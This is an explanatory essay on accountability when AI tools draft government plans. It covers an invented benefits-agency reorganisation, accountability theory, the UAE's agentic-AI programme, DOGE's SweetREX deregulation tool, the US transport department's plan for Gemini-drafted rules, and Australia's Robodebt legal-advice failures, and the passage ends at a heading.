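# Accountability when AI tools draft government plans: who signs, who audits and who can override

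## What is delegated and what accountability means

An AI planning tool is software, built on an AI model, that proposes what a public body should do, in what order and by when. An official typically gives the tool a policy goal and data on offices, staff and contracts. The tool then produces a document, which may be a draft regulation, a list of rules to delete, or an implementation schedule (a dated list of steps for carrying out a policy, with a body responsible for each). Officials and lawyers review the draft, and someone with the right title signs it. If the plan goes wrong, a court or a parliament will want a person who can answer for it, and it can be hard to say who that is when AI produced the draft.

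In an invented example, a national benefits agency serves 200,000 claimants through 30 local offices, and the government wants to serve them from 12 regional centres instead. An AI planning tool drafts a 24-month national schedule of 600 dated steps, such as ending a lease, hiring staff for a centre, transferring a block of case files and writing to the claimants concerned. Forty of the steps need a formal legal decision, and the other 560 are routine work that needs none. Counsel (lawyers who advise a public body but do not make its decisions) review the draft, and a minister signs it.

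The 560 can affect who gets served and when. Suppose the lease on a coastal office ends in month 9 and the nearest regional centre opens in month 11. Neither step looks odd on its own, but together they leave the people who use that office, about 6,700 if it is average for this example, with no counter to go to for two months. Or suppose that local staff used to arrange home visits for claimants who could not travel, and the schedule doesn't provide for them. The visits stop, although no official decided to stop them. The order of the moves also affects cost, since a region that moves late may pay for two sets of premises in the meantime. The policy goal, "move everyone within 24 months", settles none of this. Something else determined who waits, perhaps an instruction to keep rent low or a quirk of the data.

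Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, raises a general version of this worry. He argues that the human reviewer often appears only at the end of the chain, after other people have fixed the objectives, the data and the trade-offs. He separates administrative errors, such as poor data selection, from political ones, where nobody with authority has decided how to weigh competing goals such as equity and efficiency. The piece is an opinion essay, and its main example, a city management platform, is hypothetical. The problem is probably milder for schedules than for the systems Santoro describes, which keep adjusting themselves as they run. A schedule is fixed, and an official can read all 600 lines before it takes effect. But the problem remains, because the official sees one ordering without the alternatives and may never learn that someone told the tool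 to keep rent low.

In law, delegation means the lawful transfer of a power to decide from its holder to someone else. Nobody in the example has transferred such a power to the tool, but the agency has handed over the drafting, which includes a few hundred small choices.

### Five roles

| Role | What the holder does | In the invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafter | Produces the text that everyone else works from | The tool, together with the officials who pick its data and write its instructions |
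| Reviewer | Checks the draft against a standard and reports problems | Counsel, who check it against the law |
| Decision-maker | Uses legal authority to choose this plan over another | The minister for some of the 40 formal decisions, possibly other offices for the rest |
| Signatory | Lends a name to the decision when it goes out | The minister |
| Auditor | Examines afterwards, from outside, what the agency did and why | The national audit office |

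Legal authority here means the power that a constitution, a statute or a valid delegation gives a named office to take a decision.

People constantly confuse these roles, and counsel's is the easiest to misread. If a lawyer returns the draft without objections, colleagues may treat the schedule as approved, when she has reported only that she found no legal fault. Her job doesn't include choosing the order of closures. Her role also differs from an auditor's, because she advises the body responsible for the plan before it acts, while an auditor examines the plan afterwards and reports to someone else. The minister's signature shows that a decision went out in his name, but not whether he weighed anything beforehand.

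The danger in the example is that nobody makes the decision and nobody notices. No person chose to close the coastal office two months early, even though every step has a responsible body and the document is signed. The tool only proposed an order of closures, which the agency took as a starting point that somebody higher up would correct. Counsel checked only whether the plan was legal. The minister relied on counsel and assumed that the agency had thought about the order.

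### Accountability for a plan that no official wrote

Politicians use the word "accountability" for anything from openness to polite service. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens proposed a narrow definition so that one could check whether accountability exists. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires only that sanctions be possible, not that anyone impose them. The forum also need not have the power to impose them itself. Audit offices, he notes, can expose waste but usually cannot enforce a remedy, and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

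Bovens wrote about the European Union, but his model has become a common starting point for work on algorithms. *Accountability Capture* (2025), for example, draws on it to study record-keeping for algorithmic systems.

Much of what governments call accountability falls outside this definition. If the agency puts the schedule on its website, that is transparency, which Bovens regards as a precondition for accountability. It may give a forum information, but no particular body has to scrutinise that information. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that supporters of his framework take a similar view of algorithms, regarding explainability as necessary but insufficient. If the agency asks claimants for their views before the move, that is participation. If an official instructs the tool never to close two neighbouring offices in the same month, that is control, which may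 work very well but does not require anyone to justify anything.

Under this definition, the AI tool cannot be the actor, because it owes no duty to anyone and cannot be sanctioned. If someone asks why the coastal office closes in month 9, the tool may produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation is another output and is not guaranteed to describe how the date was chosen. A person or an organisation therefore has to explain the plan, even if no official wrote it.

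Suppose a parliamentary committee asks the minister about the coastal office. He could truthfully answer that the tool proposed the date and counsel saw no legal objection, which would inform the committee but not justify the date. If no official weighed the order of closures, the minister has no reasons to report and can only construct some afterwards. He can still answer for his own conduct by explaining why the agency used this tool, what instructions it gave, and how much checking he asked for before he signed. Bovens's definition concerns the actor's conduct, so accountability survives, but it now covers the care with which officials adopted the plan rather than the plan's merits, and a claimant who has lost her office will probably find that a poor substitute.

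She may also find that the forums differ in what they can do for her. Bovens lists at least five kinds:

- political forums, such as parliament, which can question the minister about anything in the schedule;
- courts, which apply detailed legal standards and so, in his view, provide the least ambiguous kind of accountability;
- administrative forums such as audit offices and ombudsmen;
- professional bodies, to which counsel would answer for the quality of the legal review, though hardly for the closures;
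- interest groups and the wider public, where he doubts that full accountability exists, because the power to judge and sanction is often missing.

These forums apply different criteria, so the same schedule could satisfy a court and fail badly in parliament.

Critics have objected most strongly to his doubt about the public. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) argues that a two-party model of regulator and developer cannot bring forward the needs of the people a system affects. It proposes the public as a third party, with opportunities to litigate and the standing to hold the forum itself to account. The objection is strong in the invented example because the 200,000 claimants are not the actor or, in any strong sense, the forum, and most of what will happen to them will happen in the 560 steps that involve no formal decision.

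Even a determined forum may struggle to find the right person, because many officials contribute to a policy and an outsider often cannot tell who contributed what. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes this problem of many hands as a difficulty in ascribing moral responsibility to any official at all. Bovens describes four ways in which forums deal with it. They can hold the organisation liable as a whole, which avoids a search for individuals. They can hold the top official responsible for everyone below, but Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search often ends there. They can hold any member liable for the whole, which is quick and mostly unjust. Or they can judge each official by his or her own contribution, which Bovens considers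 the most morally adequate approach, but which requires knowing who did what.

An AI tool makes that last requirement harder to meet in one respect, because there may be no planners who wrote the 600 steps and can tell an inquiry why the coast came before the hills. Software can keep a fuller log than a committee does, however, so the tool might make the requirement easier to meet if someone saves the log. The tool also lets everyone say they did not know. Thompson's later article gives a reason to discount that excuse. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen a particular subordinate's particular mistake, because a competent official should expect common patterns of fault and take precautions. A gap between two dates in a machine-drafted schedule looks like a fault of that sort.

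Thompson would name overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and make or recommend changes, so that after a failure everyone knows whom to blame. He concedes that, ironically, this creates more hands. His cases are the attacks of September 2001, an oil spill and a financial crisis, so applying his proposal to AI planning is an analogy, though a fairly natural one. In the example, one official would answer for the order of closures from the day the tool starts drafting.

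### How far practice has gone

In one of the boldest commitments so far, the United Arab Emirates Cabinet announced on 23 April 2026 that half of government sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with limited supervision. The government's statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and includes redesigning policies and procedures. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, wrote on X that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026).

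Later steps have come closer to planning itself. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert and a division of roles, with a team in each ministry or federal body under its minister or head, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that opened a track on strategy, foresight and policies, as ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reported. In September, WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026) announced a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisors that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and make recommendations. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of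 agentic AI. On 25 November it adopted a full strategy that aims to cut the time for developing government strategies by at least half, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

These are the government's announcements about itself, and they consist mainly of approvals and targets. It is hard to judge how much autonomy they involve. The April statement described AI that can run a series of actions "without human intervention", but by August the slogan was "Human leads, AI enables", and the November target referred to models "supported by" agentic AI. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that 50% is achievable if AI-assisted services count, and that problems of trust, governance and accountability still limit full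 autonomy in complex areas.

The May framework resembles Thompson's remedy, since it puts a named office-holder at the head of each team. But the prime minister's April criteria for performance were speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI, and the April statement names no forum that would question a minister about a particular output. In a 2026 commentary, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, called the plan reckless and dismissed speed of adoption as "a vendor's metric". Their evidence comes from systems used to judge individuals, such as the Dutch one that wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of benefit fraud. It is good evidence of the harm careless delegation can do, but only indirect evidence about AI-drafted plans.

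It remains unclear whether any government has adopted a national schedule that an AI tool drafted and only lawyers checked, and none of the cases here fits that description. The UAE's system for Cabinet decisions is the nearest at national level, but WAM describes its safeguards with the phrase "within a governed framework", which does not specify who checks a draft. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes a law passed in Brazil in 2023 as the first written entirely by AI. Governments seem to use AI less often to shape policy than to do office work. ICTworks, a website on technology and development, cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in which 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes and 33% to improve policy design. The best-documented American cases concern rules and grants: the housing department's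 deregulation tool SweetREX, the transport department's use of Google's Gemini, and the humanities grants that officials cancelled with the help of ChatGPT.

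## How an AI-drafted plan moves through a department

SweetREX is software for finding and deleting federal regulations. It is named after Christopher Sweet, a University of Chicago student who worked at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. DOGE presented the tool to HUD staff in the summer of 2025 as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". A legal non-profit critical of the administration later obtained the slides and a reviewers' guide through freedom of information requests, as Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes. The released papers, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, cover the whole process from the tool's first list to a final rule. Because they are instructions and sales material, they are good evidence of how DOGE designed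 the process but weak evidence of how closely HUD staff followed it.

### What goes into the tool

The tool works through HUD's regulations one section at a time. For each section, it fetches the statutes the regulation cites as its authority from the House of Representatives' online copy of the US Code. DOGE also wrote more than 8,000 words of instructions, built around nine criteria for what the AI should "go after".

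Four of the criteria are legal and cover rules that lack a clear basis in the best reading of the statute, raise constitutional concerns, rest on an unlawful delegation of legislative power, or settle a major question without clear authorisation from Congress. Three concern policy and cover rules that impose costs on private parties that appear to outweigh the public benefit, hinder innovation or economic development, or unduly burden business. The last two cover rules that merely restate a statute and rules that classify people by race. The guide traces the list to an executive order and to *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reading of a law just because the law is ambiguous. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official says the decision is too recent and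 too vague for a language model to apply with reasoned judgement.

The three policy criteria look weaker still. The slide on inputs lists statutes but no data on costs or benefits, and another slide describes "basic economic impact", with a more complex analysis to follow in a month or so. A model given only a rule and its statute can infer from the wording that the rule is expensive, but it can't weigh that expense against the benefits. Weighing costs against benefits is also the kind of political choice that Santoro wants someone with authority to make.

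### How the form steers the reviewer

The tool produces a spreadsheet with one row per section. Each row shows whether a statute requires the section, the tool's reasons, and which clauses to delete if the section is kept. The officials who run the programme, called the policy group, respond in yellow cells. The system ignores changes anywhere else, so they can respond to the tool's finding but not change it.

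The main question is narrower than it looks. Congress often allows an agency to make a rule without demanding it, and a lawful and useful rule of that kind could honestly get a "no" in the "Statutorily Required" column. The guide makes the proposed eliminations "the default case", so the official who wants to keep such a rule has to argue for it, ideally by showing that it is essential to the agency's core mission, its statutory duties or the integrity of a programme. The work she has to do depends on her answer:

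| Tool's finding | Reviewer's answer | Reasons she must give | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No statute requires the section | Agree | None | The section goes, and her review of it ends |
| No statute requires the section | Disagree | Three to four sentences | The section stays, and she looks for clauses to cut |
| A statute requires the section | Agree | None | The section stays, and she looks for clauses to cut |
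| A statute requires the section | Disagree | About one sentence | The section goes, and her review of it ends |
| Either | Exclude | A reason, such as a separate rulemaking | The section leaves the process |

The order of work may matter more than the sentence counts, which are the most obvious imbalance. A reviewer who chooses to delete a section is finished with it, apart from a couple of short columns, but one who keeps it must then search it for partial deletions. The guide also invites her to add deletions that the tool missed. If she proposes changes, DOGE's team goes over them with her, and lawyers join "when they are available". Lawyers may not have been available often. HUD's general counsel's office had lost 39% of its staff by June 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026).

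Experiments on deference to machines, covered in a later section, test whether people trust computers too much. This form would encourage deletion even without such trust, because a reviewer who thinks the tool is unreliable still finishes sooner by agreeing with it.

The software also uses some of her written reasons in the draft. For whole sections, it uses her explanation when it drafts the rule, so a sentence she types into a cell could end up in the government's published justification for a deletion. For individual clauses, it uses her reasons only when she adds a deletion. The guide describes her other reasons as a "note to self", so her reasons for saving a clause stay in the spreadsheet.

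### From the spreadsheet to a rule

After the policy group finishes, HUD's lawyers upload the spreadsheet. The software returns a marked-up copy of the regulation and two draft documents. One is a notice of proposed rulemaking, which asks the public to comment before the agency decides. The other is a direct final rule, a faster form that the guide reserves for routine changes unlikely to attract serious objections. The software drafts both because the second takes almost no extra effort. The lawyers edit the drafts, show them to the policy group again and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agency rules.

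After the comment period, the software groups the public's comments by similar argument. Someone at HUD selects the arguments that belong in the final rule, and the software emails a draft within minutes. DOGE's papers differ on who makes the selection. On a workflow slide, the legal team does it, but in the main presentation, programme staff review the comments and draft the final rule, and lawyers finish the text. How an agency answers objections is a substantive decision, and because the two descriptions differ, each team could reasonably believe that the other had made it.

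The spreadsheet has columns for sign-off. Under the full guide, policy leads and the lead counsel mark "YES" when they approve a row and flag any conflict between reviewers. But according to the short version of the guide, these columns are for the department's own tracking, and the AI app does not refer to them. The software, as described in the guide, would therefore not stop someone from uploading a spreadsheet in which every row still read "NO". Since elimination is the default, a row that nobody had opened would presumably go into the draft as a deletion. A manager could refuse to upload an unfinished file, and the lawyers still see the draft afterwards, but the lawyers can't tell from the draft alone which rows a colleague had read.

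All this makes the DOGE slogan "Agency Policy and Legal Teams Make All The Decisions" hard to assess. It is formally true because officials can reverse any recommendation, but that means counting their silence as a decision. If they object to 50 rows out of 1,000, they have given reasons for those 50, and the only reasons on file for the other 950 are the tool's. In the same slides, the slogan ends with "Focus on Editing", which is probably a better description of the officials' job.

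### Hours saved and minutes left

DOGE's headline claim was a fifteenfold increase in output and a 93% saving in time. The slide behind it gives average hours per regulatory section. Without AI, lawyers spend 10 hours drafting the rulemaking documents, 10 analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments, and 10 on the final rule. With AI, the slide lists 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 hours for the same tasks, reducing the lawyers' total from 30 hours to 1.2.

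FedScoop reports larger figures, a drop from 36 hours to 2.4, for the review of comments. These fit better as the total for lawyers and policy staff across all the tasks, since 36 divided by 2.4 is exactly 15, while the lawyers' figures alone would give a factor of 25. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) supports this reading, because it puts the time to process more than 100,000 comments at under half an hour.

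On either reading, the figures are the developers' estimates. The former Labor Department official called the assumptions about comments "wildly incorrect", because reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly. If so, DOGE may have understated the possible saving. The bigger worry is that people who thought the job took ten hours may not have known what it involves, and that 12 minutes is very little time for a lawyer to consider what 100,000 people wrote.

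DOGE's presentation claimed that the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks, according to a Washington Post report reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2025). Three HUD employees confirmed part of this, saying that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, and perhaps more than 1,000. If five officials had worked only on the first stage, the row-by-row review, for ten eight-hour days, they would have had 400 hours in total, or about 22 minutes per section.

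In those 22 minutes a reviewer would have to read the section and the relevant statute, check the tool's reasoning, go through the clauses, and write her three or four sentences if she disagreed. That is plenty for a short definition but seems far too little for a section on who qualifies for housing assistance. An hour spent defending one such section would use up the time for nearly three. The figure assumes five reviewers, which is a guess, and ten would have had 44 minutes per section. But "under two weeks" is an upper limit, so five reviewers would have had less than 22 minutes.

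The tool's mistakes make the shortage of time more serious. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law, still tasked with deleting half of US* reports that the tool misunderstood complex legal language at HUD. Such an error could produce a "no" for a section that a statute requires, which the form leaves the reviewer to correct. DOGE also put pressure on agencies by giving them until 1 September to produce their lists and aiming to delete half of all federal regulations.

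### The transport department's plan

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write the first draft of new rules. The report drew on internal records and interviews with six employees. More than 100 staff had attended a demonstration the month before, where the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

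Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, set the targets at a later meeting. Getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, and a rule should go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA within 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said. He added, "We're flooding the zone."

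Staff objected that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes in rules on aircraft or gas pipelines can kill people. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Another understood that staff would be reduced to proofreading the machine's text. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to giving rulemaking to a high school intern. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Neither the department nor Zerzan responded to ProPublica's questions, so the public has only the critics' account and the leaked notes. Zerzan had claimed that the department was leading a wider effort, but two administration technology officials doubted this, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

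SweetREX looks fairly careful compared with the transport department's approach. SweetREX gives reviewers a recommendation, a reason and a statute for each section, and they have to respond to something specific. A reviewer at the transport department would get many pages of fluent prose and have to work out which choices they contained. Missing material is also harder to spot in a new rule than in a list of deletions, as the demonstration accidentally showed. The pressure for speed at the transport department came from its chief lawyer, whose office might have been expected to slow things down.

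In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argues that "good enough" is the wrong standard for the courts, which can set aside a rule for errors of fact or logic and expect agencies to weigh the relevant factors and answer public comments. He sees reasonable arguments that an agency fails in these duties if it only proofreads a model's output, but concedes that these arguments are untested. If he is right, reviewing the output could require about as much human judgement as an ordinary rulemaking, and much of the promised saving would disappear.

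### The case for such tools

No official could read every federal regulation, and some regulations surely duplicate a statute or serve a programme that no longer exists. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) argues that AI is well suited to searching the regulations and pointing staff to those worth reviewing. That seems right, and it is a modest use, because an official who follows up a mistaken search result loses a few minutes. The foundation supports deregulation but has doubts about using AI in the later stages. It asks whether agencies would be giving public comments meaningful consideration if AI summarised them and an employee checked the summary. It also warns that a court could strike down a final rule over an AI error that would have been easy to fix earlier.

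A default of deletion can also be defended. Reviews normally favor the existing rule, because anyone who wants to remove it has to do the work. A government that won an election on a promise to cut regulation might fairly want to shift that burden. The problem is that an executive order supplied only some of the criteria. Whoever wrote the guide chose the sentence counts and the order of the reviewer's tasks, which affect the result without looking like policy.

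These features would be easy to change. The form could ask for three sentences whichever way the reviewer answers. The software could block drafting from a row until both review columns read "YES". Both changes would reduce the advertised 93% saving without slowing the search, which suggests that part of the saving comes from people thinking less about each section.

### What became of the two plans

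By late 2026 there was no public proof that either tool had produced a rule. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had deployed SweetREX, and its inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, would establish whether HUD had written or rescinded a rule based on SweetREX's recommendations. HUD withheld more than 100 related documents, including prompts.

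Elliott (2026) reported in WIRED, in *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How*, that Scott Langmack, the DOGE official who had sent HUD staff the instructions for reviewers, was now executive director of "deregulation AI" at the Office of Management and Budget, according to his LinkedIn profile. OIRA is part of that office, so a promoter of the tool now works in the same organisation as the officials who review the rules agencies submit.

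HUD has kept proposing deregulation. It proposed removing its rule on disparate impact, under which a housing practice can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them, and took comments until 13 February 2026, as Mondaq's *HUD Proposes To Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* reports. In the Federal Register of 28 April 2026, it proposed removing references to gender identity from its regulations, which would change 30 parts of the code. SweetREX could easily have listed the parts to change, but so could a word search. Both proposals also follow executive orders on the same subjects, which are enough to explain them without SweetREX.

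Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes the transport department's June 2026 proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, but nothing known about the proposal connects it to Gemini. The best lead on an AI-drafted rule is a Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished in January. A staff member said the department had drafted it with AI, but ProPublica did not identify the rule, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has since been published.

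The clearest confirmation of AI-assisted repeal comes from another department, Veterans Affairs, and concerns guidance, which is less formal than regulation. Democracy Forward says the department's records confirm that it used AI to repeal guidance documents that did not fit the administration's agenda. In September 2026, Bracken (2026) reported in *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* that a different AI system would start analysing every check that HUD's grant recipients write.

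## What a lawyer's review can settle

A lead counsel's "YES" in a SweetREX spreadsheet doesn't show which questions she considered. Lawyers who review a government plan normally check that the body has the legal power to do what the plan describes, and that the plan follows any legally required procedure, such as a notice period. They also check whether the body must consult anyone first, whether the plan interferes with people's rights, and whether it conflicts with another law or a contract.

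They don't normally check whether builders can finish an office by month 11, whether the data behind the plan are right, or whether another order of closures would be fairer. Legal training doesn't help much with those questions, and counsel rarely have the information to answer them. Six steps from the invented benefits agency's schedule show the split:

| Step in the schedule | What someone needs to find out | Part of counsel's check? |
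| --- | --- | --- |
| Close the coastal office in month 9 | Does the agency have the power to close it, and must it consult claimants first? | Yes |
| Transfer the coastal claimants' files to the regional centre | Does data protection law allow the transfer? | Yes |
| Tell claimants to re-register or lose their payments | Does the law allow that penalty, and is the notice long enough? | Yes |
| Open the regional centre in month 11 | Can the builders finish by then? | No |
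| Hire 25 counter staff for the centre | Is the tool's forecast of visitor numbers right? | No |
| Move the coast before the hills | Would the reverse order leave fewer people without a counter? | No |

The split is rougher than it looks in the table. The order of moves could become a legal question if many coastal claimants are disabled and equality law requires the agency to consider them. Ending the home visits might well breach a legal duty too, but no step in the schedule mentions them, so a lawyer who reads all 600 lines for legal faults would miss the problem unless she knew what local staff used to do.

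### Advice and decisions

Even on a question that belongs to counsel, the minister still has to decide what to do with their opinion. The minister can drop a lawful plan because it is bad policy, or go ahead with one that counsel consider risky. Taking that risk is sometimes reasonable, because the law is often unclear and a government that acted only when it was certain would do very little. But counsel's approval doesn't make an unlawful plan lawful.

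Officials can usually avoid unwelcome legal advice without openly rejecting it. They can ask a narrow question. A lawyer asked "Can we end this lease in month 9?" will probably say yes, but that answer doesn't address the closure of the office or the people who use it. Officials can also leave the awkward part out of their description of the plan, or keep an unwelcome answer in draft and say, truthfully, that they have received no final advice.

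Legal privilege may make it hard for outsiders to find out which of these happened. It lets a client keep confidential legal advice from courts and usually from other outsiders too. Without it, officials might stop asking lawyers questions for fear that the questions would become public. But in government the client is the agency or the minister, not the public, and the client decides whether to give up the protection. A minister can therefore tell a committee that "we took legal advice" and decline to reveal what it was. The committee learns that a review took place, but not whether counsel had doubts.

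### When counsel use AI too

Counsel may use AI themselves, for instance to compare 600 steps with a dozen statutes. Formal Opinion 512, advisory guidance issued in July 2024 by the American Bar Association, a national lawyers' body, mostly applies old duties to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and must check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. They may not give a tool work that calls for their own professional judgement. They need the client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from its users' inputs, and a standard clause in an engagement letter isn't enough. Senior lawyers must set clear policies and make sure staff follow them.

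Under the opinion, a lawyer may sometimes rely on AI summaries of a large set of contracts without reading them all, if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. That would work tolerably well for checking the notice period in hundreds of similar letters, but badly for the coastal office, where the fault lies in how the end of the lease and the opening of the centre fit together. A lawyer who read a random 60 of the 600 steps by hand would have about a 1% chance of reading both of those steps.

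The opinion concerns lawyers' own use of AI, so a lawyer who receives an AI-drafted plan from her client must rely on the general duty of competence. That duty presumably includes asking how the client produced the draft, because the answer affects how she should read it. She might trust an experienced colleague's citations after a few spot checks, but a language model can invent a statute in the middle of an otherwise sound page.

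### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for claiming back welfare payments, is the best available test of legal review, although it involved no AI. Its central fault was legal, so it was the kind lawyers are there to catch. They caught it before the scheme began, but the scheme still ran for about four years. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, made dozens of recommendations in its *Report* (2023). It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

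The Department of Human Services ran the payments and designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and for making sure the scheme complied with the legislation. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The software took a person's annual earnings from the tax office, divided them by 26 and compared the average with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the system treated her as having under-reported, and the department asked her to prove otherwise. If she couldn't, it demanded money back.

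Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 each, earning A$26,000. In the other 13 she has no job, truthfully reports zero income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit to A$50. She therefore appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. Every figure used in the calculation was correct. The errors from averaging don't cancel out, because she received no benefit in the fortnights when the average understates her pay.

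She could clear her name with payslips if she still had them. But the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might have had to account for particular fortnights several years earlier.

### What happened to the advice

Lawyers at Social Services advised in 2014 that calculating entitlements this way might not be consistent with the legislation. Cameron Brown, a former director there, later called the advice "black and white", SBS reported. But a department lawyer said nobody had shared it with Human Services.

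The Royal Commission found that a February 2015 minute to Scott Morrison, then social services minister, included the warning that averaging would require a change in the law. But the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had told officers at Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging, although he intended averaging to be central to it. The lawyers' answer was still right, but it did not seem to apply to the scheme as officials now described it.

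By January 2017 the press was questioning the scheme's legality, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, had opened an inquiry. Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services, asked a colleague what advice the department held. He told her it had plenty on particular aspects of the scheme but none on the legality of the whole process. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, wanted something quickly but doubted that the department needed formal outside advice yet, and wrote that she did not want to "scare the horses".

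Musolino recommended a full legal review, "if the department wants assurance on the legal issues", and listed seven questions, including whether the department could lawfully average a person's income when it had no other information. Golightly decided against the review. Another deputy secretary, who had received the list, testified that the matter must have fallen off the "critical path". Musolino said she would have pushed harder if she had believed there was a real problem, but the review was the way to find out whether there was one. She also said she probably would not have pushed Golightly directly, because she would not have been "brave enough".

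A stricter professional duty might not have helped. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer for an organisation must normally take the matter to higher authority when she knows that someone in the organisation is breaking the law in a way likely to seriously harm it. By her own account, Musolino suspected an issue but did not know of a breach.

The Ombudsman's inquiry shows that an agency can hand over its legal advice and still mislead. Social Services supplied a document that combined its 2014 advice with new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission considered the 2017 advice wrong and influenced by pressure on its author. In an accompanying explanation, the department claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. It withheld the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that this claim was false. An investigator who sees a lawyer's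 answer without the question and the facts behind it can easily misjudge what the lawyer ruled out.

In April 2017 the acting Ombudsman accepted the departments' legal position and concluded that the scheme complied with the law, against the recommendation of his own staff. The Royal Commission thought that his office should have seriously considered getting outside advice, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Musolino, the chief lawyer of one of those departments, then took the Ombudsman's report as a sign that others had settled the question.

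Social Services finally sought outside advice in 2018 from the law firm Clayton Utz. InQueensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022) reported that a department lawyer described the draft as potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme. Nobody had the draft finalised, and it never reached Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary and most senior official. She said she learned of it only in November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. Fear is one explanation. A former principal legal officer told the Royal Commission that people did not want to give Campbell bad news, Riotact reported.

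In May 2018, Renee Leon, the new secretary of Human Services, asked Musolino whether the scheme was lawful. Musolino said it was, citing a long-standing principle that a decision-maker may rely on the best available evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that no such principle exists. The department's specialist lawyers had misstated a real one, that officials usually have no duty to go looking for evidence. That principle may justify refusing a benefit to an applicant who hasn't proved her case, but it doesn't justify cutting a benefit based on an average. The commission attributed the error to the specialists Musolino had relied on, and did not accept that she had lied.

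The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

### The damage and the consequences

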